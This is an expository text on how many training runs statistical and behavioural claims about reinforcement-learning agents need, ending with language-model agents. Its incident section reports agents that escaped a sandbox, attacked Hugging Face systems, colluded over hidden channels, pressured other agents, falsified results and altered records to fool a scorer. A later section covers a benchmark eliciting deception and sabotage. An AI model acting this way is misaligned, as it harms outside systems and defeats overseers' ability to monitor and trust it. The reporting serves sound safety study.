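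Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the results a researcher already has. Agarwal and colleagues use a version called the stratified bootstrap. For each task, a computer randomly draws as many runs as the experiment contained, allowing repeats, and then calculates the overall score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of those scores form the bootstrap interval. The method doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. Pooling scores across tasks also helps, because 26 games with ten runs each provide 260 scores.

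The bootstrap intervals contained the true value about as often as they should with ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three, even with 26 games. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs, because it assumes that the observed runs represent everything the training method could produce.

With three runs on a single task, a bootstrap resample draws the worst run all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. Since that is more than 2.5%, and the same is true of the best run, the 95% interval extends from the worst run to the best. If scores have a symmetric distribution, all three runs fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. With five runs, a bootstrap interval is typically about 63% as wide as one based on the t-distribution.

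Tests based on the bootstrap have the same weakness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Colas and colleagues' finding that, with fewer than ten runs, such a test gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's test came closer to 5% but still exceeded it in small samples. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found very high false-alarm rates for the bootstrap with samples of 40 or fewer. Tests that use only the ranking of the scores don't solve the problem in general. The false-alarm rate of one such test, the Mann–Whitney test, rose as the samples grew when one method had skewed scores and the other didn't.

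The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With 14 maps and five runs per map, that means dropping about 17 of the 70 scores from each end and averaging the middle 36. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it because one exceptional game can dominate an ordinary mean, while a median depends little on how large most of the scores are. The interquartile mean also requires fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

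The interquartile mean can hide failed runs that would lower the mean. If five runs have win rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.74, but dropping the best and worst leaves an interquartile mean of 0.9. Patterson and colleagues object to discarding failed runs like this. They trained DQN agents in several simple environments and found rare, severe failures in nearly all of them, including a few agents that learned to jump off a cliff every time. They think the interquartile mean is most useful for combining tasks of very different difficulty.

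A small sample can miss a rare kind of run entirely, and no calculation from that sample can recover it. In one of Patterson and colleagues' environments, about 5% of DQN runs scored extremely badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these, and a sample of five has a 77% chance. Their sample of ten included none, and four of the intervals they calculated from it did not contain the true average. In that case, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate average.

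### When a small sample is enough

Patterson and colleagues point out that a confidence interval based on the t-distribution is valid even with two runs if the scores are roughly bell-shaped, but it will be very wide, and two runs are too few to check the shape. A wide interval can still exclude zero if the difference is large enough. With the spreads from Physical Deception, five runs would usually be enough to detect a change in win rate from 0.2 to 0.5. Ten runs were also more convincing in the rock-paper-scissors experiment, where one method's policies approached a known equilibrium while the other's moved away from it.

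Researchers usually keep samples small because training runs take a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games would take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Requiring 50 runs would exclude many research groups from computationally demanding tasks, or push them towards easier ones. Patterson and colleagues also mention the environmental impact of extra runs.

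These are good reasons to publish small experiments, but they don't make the results more certain. A researcher with five runs can publish every score and an interval that reflects the uncertainty, and others can later combine the data with their own. Agarwal and colleagues also prefer intervals to pass-or-fail significance tests, because people often mistake a failed test for evidence that two methods are equal.

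### Faster simulators and current practice

Some experiments now include far more runs. The study of price-setting sellers included 1,024 trained pairs, and the comparison of methods for games with hidden information included more than 7,000 training runs. If a new simulator makes training and testing 100 times faster, the ratio of training time to testing time stays the same, so the best number of tests per run doesn't change. The time that allowed ten runs now allows 1,000. The gain is smaller when updating the neural networks takes most of the time.

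Agarwal and colleagues doubted in 2021 that more computing power would solve the problem of statistical uncertainty. The problem was already serious with 40-year-old Atari games, and researchers tend to move on to more demanding tasks as computers improve.

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five seeds to test a method that rewards agents for influencing their teammates in useful ways. On one StarCraft map, MAPPO won 94.1% of battles and QMIX won 92.4%, while on another MAPPO won 47.5% and QMIX won 36.8%. If runs varied with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, five runs per method would leave an uncertainty of about ±7 points in the difference between two methods. Five runs would then be enough to separate MAPPO from QMIX on the second map but not on the first, although runs probably vary less when a team wins nearly every battle.

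Several of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier also used five to ten runs for their main results. These are only examples, so they don't show how common it still is to use five runs.

*TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) compared a new training method with six others, using one training run per method and task. The researchers tested each final checkpoint on the same 100 unseen worlds and calculated statistical significance from those 100 episodes. The new method scored highest on eight of nine tasks, and its lead over all six alternatives was significant on five.

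This design measures differences between the trained checkpoints precisely, because using the same worlds for every method removes much of the variation in difficulty. But with *R* = 1, averaging doesn't reduce the run variance, and the variance can't be estimated from the data. Using seed 42 for every method doesn't equalize the effects of chance, since the same random numbers can lead to very different training in different networks.

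On two of the control tasks, the new method's special mechanism stayed inactive, so its policies learned by the same update rule as MAPPO's. It still scored significantly higher, with 48.0 against 42.4 on one task and 41.2 against 39.2 on the other. Saleh Abadi and colleagues credit the method's different critic, the network that estimates future reward. They may be right, but a lucky run could produce the same result. Each run took only 1.2 million steps, and the researchers had tuned every method with an automated search, which normally requires many training runs. Limited computing power may therefore not be the only reason they used one seed.

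*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) shows how additional runs can change a conclusion. It compares two versions of a Connect Four player, trained with and without extra rewards for individual moves. With three seeds, the version with extra rewards won 65 of 180 games and the other won 75. The ten extra losses all came from the first seed and repeated the same sequence of moves.

The researchers then trained seven more seeds and tested each version in 180 games per seed. The extra rewards helped in two seeds, hurt in two and made no difference in three. The effects ranged from a loss of 17.2 percentage points to a gain of 16.7, with an average of −0.24. Luan and colleagues later retested the saved checkpoints from all ten seeds under identical conditions, but they did not count these games as new training runs.

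## How many training runs does a claim about behaviour need?

To claim that a training method produces robots that wait for each other, a researcher also needs a sample of training runs, but each run contributes a yes or no instead of a score. Three runs give three observations, however many episodes the researcher watches from each.

### What three, five or ten runs can show

The calculation for collisions that a viewer never sees also works with training runs in place of episodes. If a strategy arises in 20% of runs, the probability that it appears in none of five independent runs is 0.8⁵, or about a third.

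If a share *q* of all possible runs would produce the strategy, all *R* runs in a sample show it with probability *q*ᴿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true share:

$$q_{\min}=0.05^{1/R}$$

| Runs | Chance of missing a strategy that arises in 20% of runs | Lowest compatible share if every run shows it | Highest compatible share if no run shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
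| 3 | 51% | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 86% | 14% |
| 50 | Below 0.01% | 94% | 6% |

A method that usually fails to produce the strategy can therefore still produce it in three runs out of three. Mixed results are even weaker evidence. If three of five runs show the strategy, the two-sided 95% interval for the true share is 15% to 95%. The interval is 26% to 88% for six of ten runs and 45% to 74% for 30 of 50, so even 30 of 50 doesn't establish that most runs would show it.

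The same limits apply to comparisons between methods. If all three runs of one method show a strategy and none of another's three do, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.10. With five runs each, the p-value is 0.008 if all of one method's runs and none of the other's show the strategy, but 0.21 if four of one method's runs and one of the other's do.

A researcher needs 14 training runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a strategy at least once if it arises in 20% of runs, and 59 if it arises in 5%.

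### What counts as one observation

Agents that trained together are not separate observations, because each one learned in response to the others. If all four robots wait in each of five runs, counting the 20 robots separately would give a lower bound of 86%, but the five runs support a lower bound of only 55%.

The choice of unit can also change what a percentage means. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained pairs of sellers and tested whether a seller could profit by departing from the learned prices for one period. Frick reports in the abstract that departing was unprofitable in 36% of simulations, but in the introduction that 36% of the tested departures by individual agents were unprofitable. If Frick tested both sellers in every pair, the second figure could mean that neither seller could profit in 36% of pairs, or that only one seller could profit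 in 72% of pairs and both could in the rest. This matters because a pair's prices are mutual best responses only if neither seller can profit by departing.

A researcher also has to decide whether each run shows the behaviour, and that decision can be wrong. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, address this problem for experiments on people. They test each person separately and then estimate the share of the population that would show the effect. If γ is the share who would give a true positive result and α is the test's false-positive rate, the probability that a randomly chosen person tests positive is

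$$\theta=(1-\gamma)\,\alpha+\gamma$$

The same formula works for training runs. If ten out of ten runs test positive, the lower bound on γ is 73% when α is 5%, compared with 74% when α is zero. False positives matter more when few runs test positive. If no run has the behaviour, at least one of ten will test positive 40% of the time.

Ince and colleagues also show why the share can be more informative than the average. In one of their simulations, the average effect across the population was zero, but 32 of 50 people showed a significant effect, some in each direction. The estimated share was 62%, with a 96% interval of 47% to 76%. Likewise, if half of a method's runs learn to keep left and half learn to keep right, the average position is the middle of the road, although no run learned to drive there.

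The estimate covers only effects that the test can detect, so it may miss a weak tendency. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* points out that the method also does not work for a single participant, however many trials that participant completes.

### The same training, different preferences

A single-agent study shows how much can depend on the seed. Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agent ignored the coin, had also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line instead, it generally chose the gem, so it seemed to have learned the colour rather than the shape.

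Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simpler maze in which a training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, which set the network's starting values and the training mazes. They then tested every agent in the same 1,000 new mazes.

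Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. But when a green line replaced the red one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Both groups navigated the maze competently.

The likely explanation is that the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the green channel will tend to go to a green line, and one that relies on the red channel will tend to go to the gem. In a second set of 100 agents, trained against black backgrounds, an agent's choice between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and a red line. Some agents didn't fit the pattern. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the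 yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

A researcher who had used only the red line would have concluded that nearly all the runs learned the same rule. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence only about the situations tested, and adding runs doesn't change that.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave them 11 choices. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Each choice was tested in 1,000 mazes, so this agent's preference is unlikely to be due to chance in the testing. How often training produces such an agent is much less certain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also found the agent by searching many measurements for outliers, which will usually turn up something unusual. If the true rate were 1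 in 512, an experiment with five runs would have about a 1% chance of including such an agent.

The general lesson should also apply to systems with several agents, because their networks start from random values too and their rewards also leave open which of several rules the agents learn. The percentages depend on the colours, backgrounds and network in this maze, so they don't apply to those systems.

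Training agents together could make separate runs more or less alike. A small early difference in one agent changes what its partner learns, which can push two runs further apart. But an opponent may punish a rule that would be harmless in a maze, and so remove it from every run. A shared starting point can also make runs alike, as with the driving policies of Wang and colleagues. Runs that all start from one pretrained policy can't show what would happen if the pretraining were repeated.

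### Common and rare conventions in Hanabi

A study of several agents found that training runs can share their main conventions but differ on the rest. In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate to play cards in the right order. They see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints about colour or number.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculate how often a player's cards should fail if hints mean only what they literally say. They subtract the actual failure rate and call the difference the convention gap. For example, if five cards have an average failure probability of 40% and one of the five fails, the gap is 20 percentage points. A positive gap suggests the players read more into the hints than their literal meaning.

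The agents came from off-belief learning, which trains agents in a series of levels. Level 1 agents learn to take past actions literally, and agents at each later level can read more into them. At level 5, the most important convention is to play a card as soon as the partner hints at its colour. If the hints carried only their literal meaning, 41% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 0.8% do.

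Each level from 2 to 5 had five training seeds. The average gap rose from 12.3 points at level 2 to 21.1 at level 5, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.6 and 1.5 points. In every seed, the gap grew with each level. If we count only whether the gap grew, five out of five runs show with 95% confidence that it would grow in at least 55% of runs. The sizes of the gaps are stronger evidence, because the difference of 8.8 points is about 12 times its standard error. That argument assumes that no small group of runs behaves completely differently, and five runs are too few to rule out such a group.

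Fukushima and Puphal then compared the seeds on the ten situations with the largest gaps at each level. In common situations, the gap varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.9 points, or 3% to 9% of the gap, after removing the variation explained by the limited number of games. The seeds disagreed widely only in situations that made up less than 1% of plays. In one of these at level 3, the gap ranged from 13.9 to 44.8 points across the five seeds. A likely reason is that rare situations affect the score so little that training hardly favours one convention over another.

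Five seeds are therefore good evidence for what these agents do with an ordinary colour hint, but a description of a rare convention may apply to only one run.

Fukushima and Puphal also paired each of the five level-1 policies with each of the five level-5 policies, and the level-5 agent had the larger gap in all 25 pairings. Treating these as 25 independent results would give a lower bound of 89%, but they warn that the pairings are not independent. At most five pairings can be chosen without reusing a policy, and five results give a lower bound of only 55%.

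### When runs settle into separate outcomes

Runs can also end in distinct outcomes with nothing in between. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Both do best if they hunt stag together, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing, while hunting hare is safe. The game has two stable equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare.

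Each agent's policy here is a single number, its probability of hunting stag. If a partner rarely hunts stag, an agent earns more by shifting towards hare. This makes stag less attractive to the partner, who shifts too, until both always hunt hare. If both start with a high enough probability of hunting stag, the same process leads them both to hunt stag. The starting policies that lead to an equilibrium form its basin of attraction, so the random start largely determines which equilibrium a run reaches.

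With ordinary policy gradient learning, which adjusts each policy in small steps towards higher reward, 27 of 100 runs ended in cooperation. If hunting stag together gives each hunter a reward of 4 and hunting hare gives 2, the average over the runs would be 2.54, although every run would end near 4 or 2. A sample of five runs would have a 21% chance of containing no cooperative run.

A method that also accounts for how an agent's policy will affect its partner's learning reached cooperation in 42 of 100 runs. Detecting a rise from 27% to 42% with independent runs would take about 150 runs per method. The researchers learned more from fewer runs by training both methods from the same starting policies. On a grid of 441 starting policies, the new method made cooperation the usual outcome at 72 points where it hadn't been, and the reverse never happened.

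An Overcooked experiment by Shcherbinin and colleagues shows how one run can determine an average. They trained five methods with 25 seeds each in the Forced Coordination kitchen, and the median score was 0 for every method. The highest mean was 4.77, but it would have been about 0.1 without a single run that scored 117. IPPO had a lower mean, 3.10, but four of its runs learned something useful. The interquartile mean would be 0 for both methods, hiding all the successful runs. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore treat the result as fragile and don't claim that their method outperforms IPPO.

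*Coopetition-Gym v1* extended an experiment in one two-agent environment from seven seeds to ten and reported that the returns of four algorithms were 59% to 93% lower. Adding three runs with positive returns to seven others can't lower an average by more than 30%, so these figures probably compare the three new runs with the original seven. With the new runs included, the returns seemed to form two clusters, one around 3,000 and the other above 40,000.

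The researchers checked three of the algorithms with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how poorly a single-peaked distribution fits the data. With 16 runs per algorithm, the test rejected a single peak for MATD3 and MADDPG but not for M3DDPG. They concluded that M3DDPG's returns have one wide peak, but a test with only 16 runs could easily miss a second one. The 16 runs also combined different reward settings, which may have caused part of the split attributed to seeds.

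Not every game divides runs in this way. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) used 50 seeds per setting in games where one player sends a message and another responds. In one family of games, whether learning converged depended on the seed for every algorithm, and the published standard deviations imply that in at least one setting only half the runs converged. Outside that family, results varied notably between seeds in only one setting, where apparently one run in 50 failed. Ten runs would have an 82% chance of missing a failure that rare.

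### Plotting every run

A plot with one point per run shows whether an average describes typical runs or a mixture of different ones. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) includes such a plot for a single-agent task. The agent treats a patient by moving around a grid, and visiting certain gene sites in the right order starts a lasting recovery.

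The researchers trained each method with 50 seeds and tested every final policy in 50 episodes. Ordinary Q-learning, which had no memory of the sites it had visited, started the recovery in 42.2% of the 2,500 episodes. Treating those episodes as independent would give a confidence interval of about ±2 percentage points. But about the same rate could come from 50 policies that each succeed 42% of the time, or from 21 that always succeed and 29 that never do.

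Of the 50 runs, 25 started the recovery in most of their episodes and 16 did so in at most 15%, so the individual results matched neither description. In the plot of returns, the poor runs were tightly clustered and the better ones widely spread. Counting each run as one observation, 25 out of 50 gives an interval of 36% to 64% for the share of runs that usually start the recovery.

Even a plot of every final policy can mislead if the policies are still changing. At the end of training, 68% of runs of a neural network agent that saw the last four observations usually started the recovery. Over the last 20 checkpoints, 39 of its 50 runs fell at least once from a success rate of 90% or more to 20% or less, while all 50 runs of the researchers' own method stayed at 98% or above. Showing several late checkpoints for each run would reveal such drops.

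When the outcomes are distinct strategies, a researcher can also count how many runs produced each one. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) does this for simulated sellers that can see whether demand is high or low. Sellers that gave future profits a lot of weight mostly learned to charge one constant price, while those that gave them medium weight mostly learned to charge less when demand was high. Averaging prices over all the runs could make it look as if every run had a small discount when some had a large one and others had none.

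Such counts need many more runs than outcomes, and the three-hill experiment had only 50 runs for 27 outcomes.

### What a few runs can establish

One run is enough to prove that a method can produce a behaviour. If hiders reliably build forts in one hide-and-seek run, training can lead to fort building, whatever happens in other runs. The researcher still needs enough episodes from that run to show that the behaviour is not an accident.

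One run can also disprove a universal claim. If one competent team never waits, then the method that trained it doesn't always teach robots to wait. Similarly, the five compatible driving policies disprove the idea that separately trained agents always develop incompatible conventions. The counterexample has to come from the method itself, so a run with a software error or unfinished training doesn't count.

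Two runs that clearly differ show that the outcome can vary between runs, but not how often each outcome occurs. Researchers who train more runs to find out should leave the run that first drew their attention to the behaviour out of the count, since they chose to study the behaviour because that run showed it. If the first of five runs prompted the question and the other four also show the behaviour, the lower bound on how often it occurs is 47%, rather than the 55% they would get by counting all five.

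## What changes when the agents are language models?

Most of the agents described so far choose from a short list of moves. An agent built on a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, acts by writing text that sends messages, runs commands and edits files. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding results such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests.

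A language model may write down why it is acting, for example that it has stopped beside an apple to wait for its partner, whereas a viewer has to guess why a foraging robot has stopped there. A language model's actions are harder to count, though, because it can phrase the same request in many ways. Its behaviour also depends heavily on its instructions and tools, so a claim about it has to specify those as well as the checkpoint.

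### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on cybersecurity tasks. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but OpenAI reported in August that they had found a way to exchange messages and had worked on the attack together.

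Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. By their count, roughly 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

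The agents' scores would have revealed little of this. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and were looking for another way to pass. Within hours, they found a shortcut that would have earned full marks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it, so they spent days on further schemes they didn't need. Many then stopped running before they could submit an answer, probably because something outside the test shut them down.

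Recordings of easier tasks would have made discussion between agents look rare. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

OpenAI then searched the reasoning and actions in millions of past episodes. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, which hid a sharp rise in serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have. Agents also probed the surrounding computer systems more often as training went on. Some of this probing earned reward because it helped to complete a task, so the return did not reveal the problem and may have made it worse.

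These trends come from a single training run, and OpenAI was looking for conduct it already knew about from the incident. A search like that can easily miss kinds of misconduct nobody has thought of.

### Competing explanations for the cooperation

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group useful information. This is puzzling if training rewards each agent only for its own result.

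OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes that this habit carried over to situations without the tool. During training, agents sometimes left notes in shared storage, often as a memory aid. Other agents that found these notes sometimes inferred that they weren't alone and began to cooperate, and training reinforced this. This explanation accounts for agents contacting each other, but it gives no specific reason to expect that they would risk their own results.

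Some outside commentators suspect that the agents had trained with a shared group reward. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their own task, and one of them can abandon its task to find information that raises the other four agents' chances to 40%. If each agent receives 1 for its own success, the helper loses 0.2 on average. If every agent receives the group's total, helping raises each agent's expected reward from 1.0 to 1.6. Agents trained this way might keep making such sacrifices in a test that scores each agent separately. OpenAI rewarded whole teams in its hide-and-seek experiment, but that doesn't show how it trained this model.

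Others reply that the agents may have just been following instructions in their environment. If a coordinating agent hands out subtasks during training and its helpers earn reward when the final result is good, a helper can do well by following orders without considering the group's benefit. It might then treat a stranger's request as an order too.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | An agent receives a request that wouldn't help the group | An agent sees a useful sacrifice that nobody has requested | Change in training that should reduce the behaviour |
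|---|---|---|---|
| Habit from multi-agent training | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Train agents only by themselves |
| Shared group reward | It refuses | It makes the sacrifice | Reward each agent only for its own result |
| Following instructions | It complies | It does nothing | Teach agents to ignore unverified requests |

More than one explanation could be right, since multi-agent training may itself have included a shared reward or taught agents to obey each other.

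The transcripts contain evidence for both of the more specific explanations. Wijk and colleagues found agents that volunteered for risky experiments, as one would expect if they shared a reward, and agents that recruited others and pressured them to take part. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. But some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, and others continued in their place, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

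Reading alone can't establish why an agent cooperated. For example, one recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose, that its help would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. An agent that complied might have been following an instruction, trying to help the group, or simply going along because it had no score to lose by doing so. Self-interest could explain much of the other cooperation, because many agents had impossible tasks and needed the same kind of trick to pass them.

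An intervention test could separate requests from benefits by giving an agent one without the other. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the main model because they had no access to it, and OpenAI had stopped running it. Even a successful test would show only what the finished policy responds to. Finding out which part of training was responsible would require training versions of the model with different rewards.

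### Using models to read the transcripts

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to finish them. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which took about $400,000 worth of computing.

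These readers made mistakes, and the investigators took a while to notice some of them. The readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have been too charitable or made the group look better coordinated than it was. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis that needed checking. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they can't rule out that it misled them.

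The investigators could check the answers to some questions without relying on a model's judgement. For example, to find out whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had sent well over 95% of the messages.

That collection still can't show how likely an agent is to join in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board. The sample is good evidence of what participants did, but it leaves out nearly all the agents that never took part.

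### Scoring collaboration apart from success

Researchers also measure teamwork among language models with ordinary tests. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game with 100 tasks written by people. The agents have different skills and starting places, can't see each other's reasoning, and coordinate by chat. In one task, miners gather ore, a smelter turns it into iron bars, and smiths make weapons from the bars. A program checks the game at the end to decide whether the team succeeded.

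A team can succeed even if one agent does most of the work, so Shu and colleagues also measure how many actions contributed to the result. They start with the actions that completed the task and work backwards. For each earlier round, a language model judges which actions made an already counted action possible. If *C* is the set of contributing actions and *T* the set of all actions, the score is

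$$\text{CCE}=\frac{|C|}{|T|}$$

In one example, 12 of a team's 27 actions contributed, for a score of 0.44. A failed task scores zero, whatever the agents did.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average score, all tasks | Average score, completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | About 0.62 |

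(The last DeepSeek figure is its overall score divided by its success rate.)

Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of even the best model's actions contributed to success, but the overall score is low mainly because failed tasks count as zero. On the tasks Gemini completed, about 61% of its actions contributed. A team that does nearly everything right but runs out of time gets the same zero as a team that wanders around, so the overall score partly measures task success. Scoring only completed tasks avoids this problem, but each model completed a different set of tasks, and DeepSeek's may have been easier.

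A person checked the judge by labelling 84 of the same actions, and agreed with it on 69, or 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.64. If the 84 judgements were independent, the interval for the agreement rate would be about 73% to 89%, but they come from only 11 tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger. The researchers told the judge to count marginally helpful actions, so they describe the score as an upper limit on useful work.

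The models' overall ranking stayed the same with three different judges, but that ranking depends largely on success rates, which the judge doesn't affect. With one alternative judge, Claude Haiku's overall score fell from 0.294 to 0.241. Counting only completed tasks, its score fell from about 0.65 to 0.54, a drop much larger than its lead over Gemini. The choice of judge may therefore change which model appears to waste fewer actions.

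The judge also infers causes from a transcript, without replaying the game to see what happens if an agent acts differently. Shu and colleagues tested the value of communication more directly by turning off the chat, and Gemini teams then completed 22.9% of tasks. That figure matches 8 out of 35, so it probably comes from a smaller set of tasks on which Gemini teams with chat completed 54.3%. Counting messages would have been a poor substitute for this test, since GPT-5 Mini sent the most, at 44 per task, but came third in tasks completed.

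### Combining model judges with mechanical checks

*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) presents a program that creates situations in which agents might show a particular behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour in ordinary language, and the program picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135 or invents new ones. It then changes the rules, the opponents or the agent's instructions to make the behaviour worthwhile for the agent.

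Two kinds of evaluator examine each episode. Language models read the transcript and apply written criteria, while mechanical checks look at facts the game records, such as points and penalties. If *M* is the mechanical result and *S* the model judges' average, the final label is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M=1\\ S & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An episode counts as showing a behaviour if either the judges or a mechanical check flags it, so a check can add a case the judges missed but can't overrule one they flagged. Gu and colleagues chose this rule because the checks seldom raise false alarms but miss some forms of a behaviour. The combination also keeps the false alarms from both sources. If the judges wrongly flag 10% of episodes without the behaviour and the checks independently flag 5%, together they flag 14.5%.

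The researchers tested five models in 204 scenarios, with three episodes per model in each. For 60 of the scenarios, they could also run a matching game without the changes.

| Behaviour | Episodes with an attempt | Change from the matching game, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 79.6% | +14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |
| Deception | 54.8% | +5.9 (−4.5 to 17.6) |
| Betrayal | 49.7% | +9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9) |
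| Sabotage | 43.1% | +16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |
| Exploiting loopholes | 30.3% | +20.0 (1.1 to 44.4) |
| Covert coordination | 13.3% | −0.2 (−4.3 to 3.8) |

The changes raised attempts by an average of 10.9 points across the six behaviours (interval 4.2 to 18.1), but the individual intervals for four of the six include zero. The attempt rates also don't measure how often these models deceive or betray anyone in ordinary use, because the program designs the scenarios to encourage such behaviour.

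The judge model's labels matched human labels in 49 of 57 episodes from catalogue games and 48 of 54 from newly invented ones. Two people agreed with each other in 17 of 20 episodes from catalogue games and 23 of 29 from new ones. By this measure, the judge model was about as reliable as another person. Criteria written for each game did slightly worse than general ones.

Even a fairly accurate judge can greatly overstate how often a rare behaviour occurs. If it detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other episodes, a behaviour that occurs in 5% of episodes will seem to occur in 14%. Errors of that size could account for much of the 13.3% measured for covert coordination.

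Gu and colleagues also describe misjudgements. In the game Avalon, the judges found 15 episodes in which an agent fully carried out a cooperative act but counted only two as successful, mostly because the cooperating player was later assassinated. The criteria required a mutually beneficial outcome, which the judge sometimes took to mean winning the game. In another game, an agent misread the rules, wrongly concluded that an ally had betrayed it, and so tried to recruit other players. A judge could correctly label its messages to them as attempts at covert coordination, even though they came from a misunderstanding.

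### Written reasoning as evidence

Agents' written reasoning can distinguish motives that their behavior alone does not. At the height of the Hugging Face attack, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents' reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the group's search for a way to cheat. Agents also wrote about altering the records of their own actions. In every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, with no mention of fooling people.

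These statements help researchers form hypotheses, but they don't prove what caused the behaviour. If an agent alters records only to fool a scorer, it should stop when it learns that no scorer will read them, and they could test that.

The records may also be unreliable. In the foraging game, the simulator records every move, and the robots can't change the recording. But in the OpenAI incident, about 7% of the transcripts contained results that the agents had falsified. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious trials, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

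Wijk and colleagues found that the agents didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Other models might reveal less in their reasoning. If a model could solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, or control what the reasoning shows, a transcript with nothing suspicious in it would be weaker evidence of good conduct.

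### Models trained only once

Researchers can still repeat the reinforcement learning stage for smaller models. In *DAGent*, Liu, Sun and Tan (2026) built a research assistant in which one agent plans a set of subtasks and others carry them out. They trained two versions from Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, using a different reward for each. The standard version rewarded every agent for a correct final answer. The modified version gave less credit to agents whose work didn't feed into the answer and penalised badly formed plans. They trained each version with three random seeds.

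| Test | Standard reward | Modified reward | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 ± 1.2 | 49.6 ± 1.0 | 3.6 (1.1 to 6.1) |
| GAIA | 50.8 ± 1.1 | 53.4 ± 1.0 | 2.6 (0.2 to 5.0) |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 63.0 ± 1.0 | 65.7 ± 1.5 | 2.7 (−0.4 to 5.8) |

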